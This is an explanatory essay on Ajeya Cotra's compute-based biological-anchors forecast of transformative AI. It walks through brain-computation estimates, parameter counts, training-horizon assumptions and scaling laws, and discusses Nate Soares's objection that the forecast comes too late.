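# Cotra's compute-based forecast of transformative AI and Soares's objection that it is too conservative

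## The forecast, the objection and the terms they use

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. One way to forecast its arrival is to estimate how much computation it would take to build and when somebody could afford that much. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which uses the human brain as a reference point and gives a median date of about 2050. In 2021 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, called estimates of this kind "pretty conservative", meaning that they put powerful AI too late. He argued that human-level intelligence may need less computation than a human brain performs, and that new insight may matter a great deal over several decades.

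### Two reports and a review

Cotra wrote her report at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety among other causes. The foundation had asked her for it, according to *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the dispute. She recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that she did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. This period began three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 and ended a month after it released GPT-3. On September 18, 2020, she posted the result on the forum LessWrong as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned that it might well contain errors and asked people not to share the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter. Open Philanthropy now lists the report among its staff's key writings on AI, but stresses that it has no institutional view on the subject.

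Cotra's report runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a visual summary of it called *Grokking Bioanchors*, which says that probably few people have read the whole report. By then, people working on AI governance were already using Cotra's results.

Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, studied a different question. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, posted on April 28, 2021, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely it is that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the question into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. Timing matters mainly to the first premise, that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build AI that outperforms the best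 humans at some important tasks, makes and carries out plans, and accurately models how gaining power would affect those plans. In the 2022 version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says he will not spend much time on this premise. He refers readers to Cotra and two other Open Philanthropy investigations, notes that Cotra's model gives a more than 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070, cites some survey and forecasting-platform figures, and puts his own probability for the premise at around 65%.

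Soares's remark about Cotra comes from *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his review of Carlsmith's report. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) lists it as one of several public reviews of the report. Soares warned that his comments were quick and colloquial. The published text includes Carlsmith's replies between the paragraphs and summaries of some of Soares's answers. Soares put the probability of the report's opening premise at about 85%, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of about 65%, and listed six reasons for putting it that high. Most of them concern how fast AI had been improving and how few clear obstacles anyone could still name. He mentions Cotra's model in the fifth reason.

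### Training, running and effective compute

A neural network is a large arithmetical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the process of setting them. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, summarizes Cotra's report for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He gives the example of a network that has to tell dogs from cats. Its trainers feed it a million labeled photos, and after each one an automatic procedure adjusts the network to make it slightly more likely to get similar photos right. People usually call the finished network a model.

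The unit of computation in this debate is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. The two are as easy to confuse as miles and miles per hour, but the mistake matters more here because the figures are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

A hypothetical network has one billion parameters and processes text one word at a time. Cotra notes that in a simple architecture, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition every time data passes through the network, so processing each word takes about 2 billion FLOP. A person reads perhaps four words a second, so at human reading speed the network needs about 8 billion FLOP/s, which is its running compute.

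Faster chips could run the same network at 4,000 words a second, using 8 trillion FLOP/s, without making it bigger or more capable per word. To keep speed out of the comparison, Cotra counts operations per subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. The faster version completes 1,000 subjective seconds per clock second, so its running compute is still 8 billion FLOP per subjective second.

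Training the network on 10 billion words, at 2 billion FLOP a word, takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This total is the training compute. In practice, adjusting the parameters roughly triples it, but the example ignores that extra computation. A person reading without a break would take about 79 years to finish the training text.

Suppose a few years later somebody finds a better training method, which reaches the same performance with a quarter of the operations. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures it by the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method uses compute C and a new method matches its performance with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). In the example, f(C) is 4 when C is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

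If the developer's budget also grows tenfold, to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method achieves what the old one would have achieved with 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That larger figure is the effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It has grown by a factor of 40, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, though only a factor of ten came from extra hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimates that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute accounts for a factor of 300,000 and algorithms for the remaining factor of 25.

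The multiplication assumes that the gain of four, measured at one scale, also holds at ten times that scale, and it may not. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes a hypothetical innovation that reduces the compute needed by a factor of two in a tiny network and a factor of ten in an enormous one. A single number also doesn't distinguish between reducing the compute needed for an existing ability and reaching an ability no system had before. *GATE* uses effective compute anyway, as a useful simplification, and so do nearly all other forecasts of this kind.

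### The forecast in three steps

Cotra narrows the question of when transformative AI will arrive to the year in which an AI project might be able to obtain enough computation to train a "transformative model". This means a single model that would have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution once many copies of it were running. She focuses on compute because she thinks it is the most likely bottleneck. Epoch AI gives some of the reasons for this focus. Several techniques behind the success of modern AI had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers got more computing power. Performance also improves fairly predictably as training runs grow, and compute, unlike ideas, is easy to measure.

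Cotra begins with the compute requirement, which is the training compute that a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020. No one has trained such a model, so she can't measure the requirement directly. She instead takes the brain as proof that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, and uses several biological quantities, her "biological anchors", as starting guesses. The guesses differ by many orders of magnitude, and she combines them into a probability distribution.

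Cotra then estimates how much computation an AI project could afford over time, based on growth in the amount someone would spend on a single training run, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms.

The last step is to find where the two meet. Write R for the compute requirement in FLOP, M for the money available in a given year, P for the operations per dollar in that year, and A for the algorithmic gain since 2020. Training a transformative model becomes affordable in the first year in which

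M × P × A ≥ R.

The left side is the effective compute that money can buy. Since R is uncertain, Cotra gets a probability for each year instead of a single date.

Because the left side grows exponentially, even a huge mistake about R moves the date by a limited amount. If affordable effective compute rose tenfold every five years, for example, a requirement a thousand times smaller would bring the date forward by 15 years. Soares's objection would therefore change the forecast much only if the brain-based figure were too high by orders of magnitude, or if the left side grew a good deal faster than Cotra supposed.

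### Soares's fifth point

Soares's objection is two sentences long. It seemed to him that "the Cotra-style compute-based model provides pretty conservative estimates", because he didn't "expect to need human-level compute to get human-level intelligence" and because he thought new ideas might well turn out to matter a great deal, above all over a period as long as 50 years.

Karnofsky calls a forecast too conservative if it has transformative AI coming later than is realistic, and too aggressive if sooner. Cotra labels the late and early versions of her own forecast in the same way. This use of "conservative" can mislead, because an engineer's conservative estimate leaves a margin of safety, and for somebody worried about AI the safe course would be to prepare for an early date.

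Cotra's method tends to give dates that are somewhat too late. Training one giant model with the techniques of 2020 is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, as Epoch AI points out, and a route that needs less compute might open first. The date for the brute-force route is therefore a "soft upper bound" on the date for any route. Karnofsky also suspected that Cotra's forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, although his own best guesses stayed close to hers. Soares's view that the forecast was too late was therefore not very controversial, even at Open Philanthropy, but the size of the error needs an argument.

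His two reasons apply to different parts of the inequality. The claim about human-level compute concerns R. If intelligence needs fewer operations than the brain figures suggest, R was too high from the start, whatever researchers go on to discover. The claim about insight depends on future discoveries, which is why Soares ties it to a span of 50 years. New ideas could make A grow faster than its past trend, or lead to a kind of system whose compute needs have little to do with those of a 2020 neural network. Either claim could be true without the other, though they overlap in practice, since a new idea is one way to get human-level intelligence from less compute. Carlsmith answered only the claim about insight, noting that Cotra's report already adjusts for algorithmic progress.

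The difference between Carlsmith's and Soares's percentages is not a precise measure of their disagreement, because they are forecasting different kinds of AI. Carlsmith's 65% is for planning systems with the three properties he lists. Soares says he is working with his own concept, AI that can carry out long and deep chains of thought, and he uses the looser term AGI (artificial general intelligence). Cotra forecasts a third kind, the transformative model, which she defines by its effect on the world. Someone could accept all of Cotra's arithmetic and still differ from Carlsmith about 2070 because they had a different kind of AI in mind.

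Soares did not develop the objection in his review, which was of Carlsmith's report and discussed Cotra's model only in passing. Carlsmith said that for his own timelines he was "mostly leaning on work by other folks". Rohin Shah, who summarized both the report and the review in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), found that Soares's argument for shorter timelines was structured so differently that it was hard to turn into concrete disagreements with Carlsmith. The fuller case has to come from Soares's other remarks and from people who argued along similar lines, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who criticized Cotra's method at length.

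### Two meanings of "human-level compute"

Soares's phrase "human-level compute" could mean either the number of operations per second that a working brain performs or the total number of operations that went into producing a capable brain. These quantities are not interchangeable. The invented network above, for example, needs 8 billion FLOP per subjective second to run and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

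The total for a human depends on when the counting starts. Cotra considers the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Thirty-two years contain about a billion seconds, so this total is about a billion times the per-second figure. She also considers the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, which is vastly larger. But in the scenarios she gives the most weight, she uses the brain's operations per second to set the size of the model, then works out the training compute from what is known about training neural networks.

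Soares did not say which meaning he intended, and the strength of his claim depends on it. If he meant operations per second, he expects a model that performs fewer of them than a brain to match human intelligence, and a smaller model would normally also take less computation to train. If he meant the total over a lifetime, he expects machines to learn from scratch with less computation than a growing child uses, which is a much bolder claim in a debate about 2020 algorithms. If he meant the total over the whole of evolution, the claim is mild, and Karnofsky already regarded the evolutionary figure as very conservative.

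## How the human brain sets the size of the model

Cotra's forecast starts by estimating how large a transformative model would have to be, using the human brain as a guide. She relied on her colleague Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. Cotra raised this to 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second for a machine-learning model, and from that figure estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that the brain figure was the forecast's most important input, because all of her anchors depend on it.

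### Carlsmith's count of the brain's operations

Carlsmith set out to estimate how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. Because his training is in philosophy, he consulted more than 30 experts, and he warned that the science was far from settled. The amount he was looking for may be more than the minimum. Similarly, counting the bricks in a bridge shows that this many can span the river, but not whether a better design would need fewer. Even a perfect count of the brain's operations would therefore not show whether Soares is right that human-level intelligence can run on less.

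Carlsmith tried four methods and gave most weight to the one he calls mechanistic, which means adding up the operations it would take to model the brain's cells. Neurons, the cells that do most of the brain's signaling, send each other electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a branching fiber to junctions called synapses, where it can make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith argues that a cell affects what a person does only through the signals it sends, so a model that reproduces the signals can leave out much of what goes on inside the cell. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), his shorter account of the study, he multiplies three quantities:

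| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP to model the effect of each spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Cotra quotes a slightly wider range of rates from the study, 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which at most doubles the total.

A single FLOP is enough for a simple model in which an arriving spike just adds something to the next neuron's input, and the allowance of up to 100 covers more complicated ones. A model also has to compute when each neuron fires, and Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. With about 10¹¹ neurons, that again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, and he doesn't expect the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to add much.

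Cotra gave Filan a short derivation of the central estimate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A synapse fires about once a second and does the equivalent of 1 to 10 FLOP each time, so the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for either 10¹⁴ synapses at 10 FLOP or 10¹⁵ synapses at 1 FLOP. The brain has roughly a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so computation inside neurons would dominate the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse.

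Carlsmith's other methods gave less reliable estimates. One was to take a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate and scale up to the whole brain. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If it did nothing but recognize pictures, the whole brain would need only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and the networks still made mistakes that people don't. Carlsmith took these comparisons as weak evidence that his main range wasn't much too low. Estimates based on the retina varied widely depending on the model. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the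 whole brain, while an older estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

Physics puts a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Converting this to a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he put the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He only sketched another method, based on how much information moves around inside the brain.

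Carlsmith found the case for numbers below his main range stronger than the case for numbers above it. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modeling every one may be unnecessary. The brain also evolved under limits on size and energy use, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. In favor of higher numbers, one very detailed network model of a single neuron could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith acknowledged that his way of choosing experts may have favored those who leaned toward low requirements.

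By this count, computers fast enough to run a brain-sized model already existed in 2020. A V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had based earlier forecasts on when computers would match the brain. Cotra told Filan that such forecasts tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030, and that they were too early because they underestimated what it would take to find the right program to run.

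### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not displaced Carlsmith's figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives the same range for the number of synapses but higher firing rates, typically 0.5 to 4 spikes a second in recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus. Many of these recordings come from patients, so they may not be typical of healthy brains. Putting the higher rates into Carlsmith's multiplication raises the result only four- or fivefold, to between 5 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, uses an average of 0.7 spikes a second, well within the range Carlsmith used. Its figures imply 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, before allowing for operations that take more than one FLOP.

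Published totals differ much more than these measurements do, mainly because researchers disagree about what to count. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and puts the range in the literature at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The low end comes from counting only spikes that cross synapses. Adding the computation in a neuron's receiving branches, and then the slower chemical processes around the neuron, raises the total by orders of magnitude.

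*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives the highest recent figures, with 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ by another. The lowest figure corresponds to 86 billion neurons that each need 1,000 FLOP per step and take 1,000 steps a second. That step rate is close to the fastest a neuron can fire, but neurons average about one spike a second. At the average rate, the same formula would give roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

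### Why the model gets ten times more than the brain

Cotra gave reasons why a model built with the methods of 2020 might need more computation than a human brain, and reasons why it might need less. She started with a "virtual human", a program that could do any job a person can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. She thought such a program would be enough to transform the economy, but that a less capable one could be enough too. She told Filan that, for this reason, she might have cut the brain figure by a factor of about ten if machine-learning designs were as good as evolution's.

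But human designs usually compare badly with natural ones. Eyes have higher resolution than cameras, take up less space and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but they are far more expensive to manufacture. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised Cotra, briefly surveyed such pairs and found that human technology typically uses 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as its natural counterpart and costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Running a brain seemed to Cotra more like using energy than like manufacturing something, so she assumed a penalty of about two orders of magnitude. After subtracting one order of magnitude for the less demanding target, she raised the estimate tenfold, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶.

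This is a judgment, and Cotra allowed for the right number to be about a thousand times higher or lower, a range that includes even the highest of the recent brain estimates. She meant the factor of ten to describe the designs of 2020 and expected the gap with nature to narrow. *GATE* made a similar adjustment in 2025. To estimate the computation needed to automate the hardest tasks, it started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and added one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient.

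The assumption is that a machine with transformative abilities would use as much computation per subjective second as the human brain, give or take a modest factor. This could be true even if the machine didn't work like a brain, and a computer of that speed would still be useless without the right software. Soares's first reason contradicts this assumption if he meant operations per second. Cotra considered a model that runs on only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, but thought it quite unlikely. Machine-learning designs would have to be much more efficient than those produced by natural selection, and she saw no strong reason to expect that.

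### Bees, mice and models

Existing models offer a rough check on the assumption. If a network the size of an insect's brain can do about what the insect does, brain size is a reasonable guide to model size. By Cotra's estimates, as Karnofsky summarizes them, a large model before 2020 was about the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3 was a bit smaller than a mouse's brain and less than 1% the size of a human's. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while a house mouse has about a trillion synapses.

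An AI system's size is easier to compare with an animal brain's than its abilities are. Cotra judged that AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about as impressive. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander asked, "Impressive at what?" The question is fair, since AlphaStar can only play StarCraft, which bees don't do. An intern at Open Philanthropy looked for abilities that bees and AI systems share. According to Karnofsky, the intern concluded that AI could match the most impressive things bees are known to do, apparently with about 1,000 times less computation. Taken at face value, this would make machine learning more efficient than brains, whereas Cotra had assumed it was less efficient. But the comparison didn't correct for the many other things a bee does with the same brain.

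In 2020, no model could learn a complex new game within several minutes of play. Cotra estimated that if this ability takes a network at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain, training one by ordinary methods would have cost about $200 million. That was far more than anyone was then known to have spent on a training run, so the lack of such a model didn't count against her assumption. Karnofsky suggested watching how models compare with animals that have brains of a similar size. If the models turn out to be more capable, the forecast probably overestimates how large a transformative model has to be.

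### From operations to parameters

Cotra also needed the number of parameters, because it determines how much data a network needs for training. A forward pass, one trip of data through the network, takes 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in typical designs. She also needed the number of passes per second, which she put at 0.1 to 10. If parameters are like synapses, each should be used about 0.1 to 2 times a second. A model that handles one word per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up with a person, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and read somewhat faster. If each pass produces an action, matching human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds takes 4 to 10 passes a second.

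Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra thought the true number was more likely to be toward the low end, because researchers would try to get by with fewer parameters to save on data. For simplicity she divided by about 30:

10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

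This parameter count is well within the range for the number of synapses in a human brain, so the factor of ten makes the model larger than a brain in operations but not in parameters. Alexander's summary gives 10¹⁵ because he divides by 10 instead of 30.

Three hundred trillion parameters is about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has. It is also hundreds of times more than today's largest networks have, which is roughly 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters according to *Hostages* (2026). The conversion from computation to parameters depends on the design. Cotra mentions Google's GShard, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each pass and so can have many more parameters for the same amount of computation. She also notes that a system could in theory do a great deal of computation with very few parameters.

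## From model size to training compute

The compute needed to train a network depends on its size, here 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and on how much experience it has to process. Cotra was much less sure about the experience than about the size. Her central estimates of training compute ranged from 10²⁸ FLOP, if a child's learning is the right guide, to 10⁴¹ FLOP, if evolution is. She put three quarters of her probability on anchors with medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

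### The formula

For her main anchors, Cotra calculates

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that go into one training example. The model needs K × P^α examples. Cotra took the constants K and α from research on how existing networks learn, setting K at 1,700 and α at 0.8. With α at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many examples.

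The $200 million estimate for a model that can quickly learn a new video game comes from this formula. Learning an unfamiliar game takes a person hours, so Cotra set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She gave the model 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, which puts it between a bee and a mouse in size. It then needs

1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples,

and each example takes 3,600 × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The product is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. (Her text prints 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but her answer is the one for 3 × 10⁹.)

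With the brain-based figures, F is 10¹⁶ and P is 3 × 10¹⁴, so the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts one subjective second, training takes 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If each lasts a subjective year, training takes about 30 million times as many FLOP.

Training compute grows almost with the square of model size, because a larger model performs more operations per second and also needs more examples. If a tenth of Cotra's figure for model size were enough, training would take about 60 times less computation, and with a hundredth it would take about 4,000 times less. Soares's claim about human-level compute would therefore greatly affect the estimate of training compute if he meant operations per second.

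### How many examples per parameter

Theoretical results generally suggest that the number of examples should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which would make α equal to 1. The measurements available in 2020 differed from this value and from each other. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had studied scaling laws for language models, which describe how performance improves with size, data and compute. Their results implied an α of 0.37 or 0.74, depending on what one measured, while an earlier study of several kinds of network implied 1.39. Cotra relied mainly on the OpenAI work and chose 0.8, with a wide range around it. She told Filan that Kaplan's models had at most a billion parameters, though GPT-3 had since extended the trend to 175 billion.

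The figure of 0.37 came from a rule for spending a compute budget. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), the rule was that developers with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words). Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so that α is 1. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which used the same compute as their earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

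The usual rule of thumb is now about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher used only one or two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant as models grow because extra parameters and extra data reduce a model's errors at similar rates. Other groups have also found that parameters and data should grow together, though *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result, cites evidence that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data is better.

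The revision has a limited effect on Cotra's estimate because she had already chosen a value close to the theoretical one. For a model of GPT-3's size, her formula calls for 1.7 trillion examples and the newer rule for 3.5 trillion tokens, while OpenAI used 300 billion. The gap between her formula and the newer rule grows with model size. At 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, her formula gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples and the newer rule 6 × 10¹⁵, about nine times as many. Training a brain-sized model would then take roughly an order of magnitude more compute than she estimated, whatever the horizon.

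Updating α alone makes the forecast later, because it adds the compute needed to train on more data. But Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size with the same training compute, so the discovery behind the update also made training more efficient. This suggests that a model with fewer than 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters might be good enough if it had more data. Updating α alone doesn't count any saving from a smaller model, because Cotra's method sets the model's size based on the brain before it considers data. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but they do this to get small models that are cheap to run, not to minimize training compute.

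### What counts as one example

The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra gave Filan several examples. A language model predicts the next word, and the prediction is scored immediately. A StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before the game ends in a win or a loss. A student may spend an hour on a difficult math problem before looking up the answer. In evolution, an animal lives for years, and the feedback is whether it reproduced.

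Cotra distinguished a long horizon from noisy feedback. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its guesses needs more pictures, but it can process them all at once. A robot learning to make coffee has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait and pour, in that order, before anybody can tell whether it succeeded. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that their horizons would be about the same, since horizons had been getting longer. Programs that played Atari games in 2015 had horizons of about seven seconds, and by 2020 programs for more complex games had horizons of minutes.

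The horizon describes the examples used in training. It differs from the length of task that a finished model can carry out, which evaluators now measure for AI agents in hours of human work. A game of Dota 2, for example, takes around 20 minutes, but Cotra notes that OpenAI's program learned to beat strong human players with a horizon of only about two minutes. The program was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy didn't matter much. A customer-service call may last several minutes, but much of what a model has to learn to handle one is how to write sensible English, and for that it gets feedback on every word.

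### Why the horizon might be long

Cotra thought a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to transform the economy by itself. It would have to pick up unfamiliar jobs, or do the hardest parts of scientific research, where much of what matters is not in any training data. Ordinary training is very inefficient. AlphaStar practiced StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3 read for the equivalent of about 3,000 years and was still much less useful than a person in nearly all jobs that involve language.

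Cotra doubted that researchers would soon hand-design a learning method as efficient as a human's. She thought they would more likely use meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model with its own, better way of learning. Finding out which of two models learns better requires watching both learn, which could take a long time if the skill is complex. Evolution seems to have improved animals' ability to learn over many generations, each lasting months or years. She took this as a reason to start from a horizon of months or years, before considering how researchers might shorten it.

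Such training could take place in a simulated world where copies of a model compete and cooperate for several subjective years at a time. A model might also spend subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and get feedback only at the end. On fast hardware, those years might take a few hours of real time, but the computer would still have to perform every operation.

### Why it might be short

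Researchers may be able to give feedback long before the final result is known. Small children do their homework and brush their teeth largely for adults' immediate approval, although the benefits come much later. Human overseers could likewise reward a model for sensible steps, or train it to imitate experts. Researchers can also break a long problem into short ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, searches through many possible moves and then trains its network to predict the search's outcome. Cotra thought a model might similarly learn short steps of reasoning, combine them into a long argument, and then learn to reach the conclusion directly.

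Some long-term behavior may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra imagines a program that has to learn to control a complicated body, and also that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Learning to walk is hard, but the program gets quick feedback on it. Only the rule "keep going left" takes a long time to test, and that rule is easy to learn. If 999 of 1,000 examples last one step and the other lasts 10,000, the average example lasts only about 11 steps.

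The effective horizon depends heavily on what share of the training examples must be long. If 1% must last a year, the average is at least three and a half days. Cotra also considered a pattern in which a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest examples, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, up to examples that last 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. She began her investigation inclined to think the long examples would dominate, and ended it very uncertain.

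### Tests of the horizon assumption

When Cotra spoke to Filan in 2021, nobody had directly studied the effective horizon length. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested whether a longer horizon requires proportionally more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. In their simplest experiment, a network labeled handwritten digits and got a reward for each correct answer. They changed the learning method to spread the credit for each reward over more and more earlier guesses, up to a horizon of 256 steps, and counted how many digits the network needed to see before it was right 99% of the time.

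The number grew roughly as a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. At long horizons the proportional part dominates, so Cotra's formula is a fair approximation there. The result gives a lower estimate of training compute than strict proportionality would. But in the forum discussion *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a commenter explaining the paper notes that the experiment ignores how rare rewards can be in long tasks, which could raise the estimate again. The digits were also independent of one another, so the network never had to explore to find out what earns a reward.

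Hilton and colleagues found similar scaling patterns in several video games, which supports extending the formula beyond language. However, the amount of training needed to use compute efficiently varied by task. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on recognizing handwritten digits.

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a researcher at Epoch AI tentatively concluded that horizon length isn't much use for estimating the compute requirement. Horizon length is hard to measure, and developers can do most of the training on short tasks before moving to a few long ones, in which case using the full length of a task as H would overestimate the compute. The formula might still work for each phase of training separately. The researcher suggested leaning toward shorter horizons, because developers had already turned many long problems into short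 ones.

### The six anchors

Since Cotra couldn't settle on one horizon, she divided the possibilities into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor. She added three more that rest on other biological quantities:

| Anchor | What training would require | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A multiple of what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
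| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all ancestral nervous systems computed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

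Epoch AI gives different figures, with weights of 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long horizon, and medians of 10³² and 10³⁷ respectively.

The medians come from simulations that drew each input from a range of values, so multiplying the central values reproduces them only roughly. The middle of the short-horizon range is about 32 seconds, for which the formula gives 2 × 10³² FLOP, or 20 times Cotra's median. The same calculation gives about seven times her median for the medium horizon and twice for the long one.

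The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. A model that needed only that many parameters would need far fewer training examples, though each would last years. The newer scaling laws hardly change this estimate because the parameter count is so low. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, which would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step instead of the usual 1 to 100. She found it more plausible that the genome's size shows how much of an ordinary network's training has to use long examples. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by this reasoning a model that quickly learns new video games should have cost under $3 million to train. Researchers had tried to build such models but had not yet succeeded.

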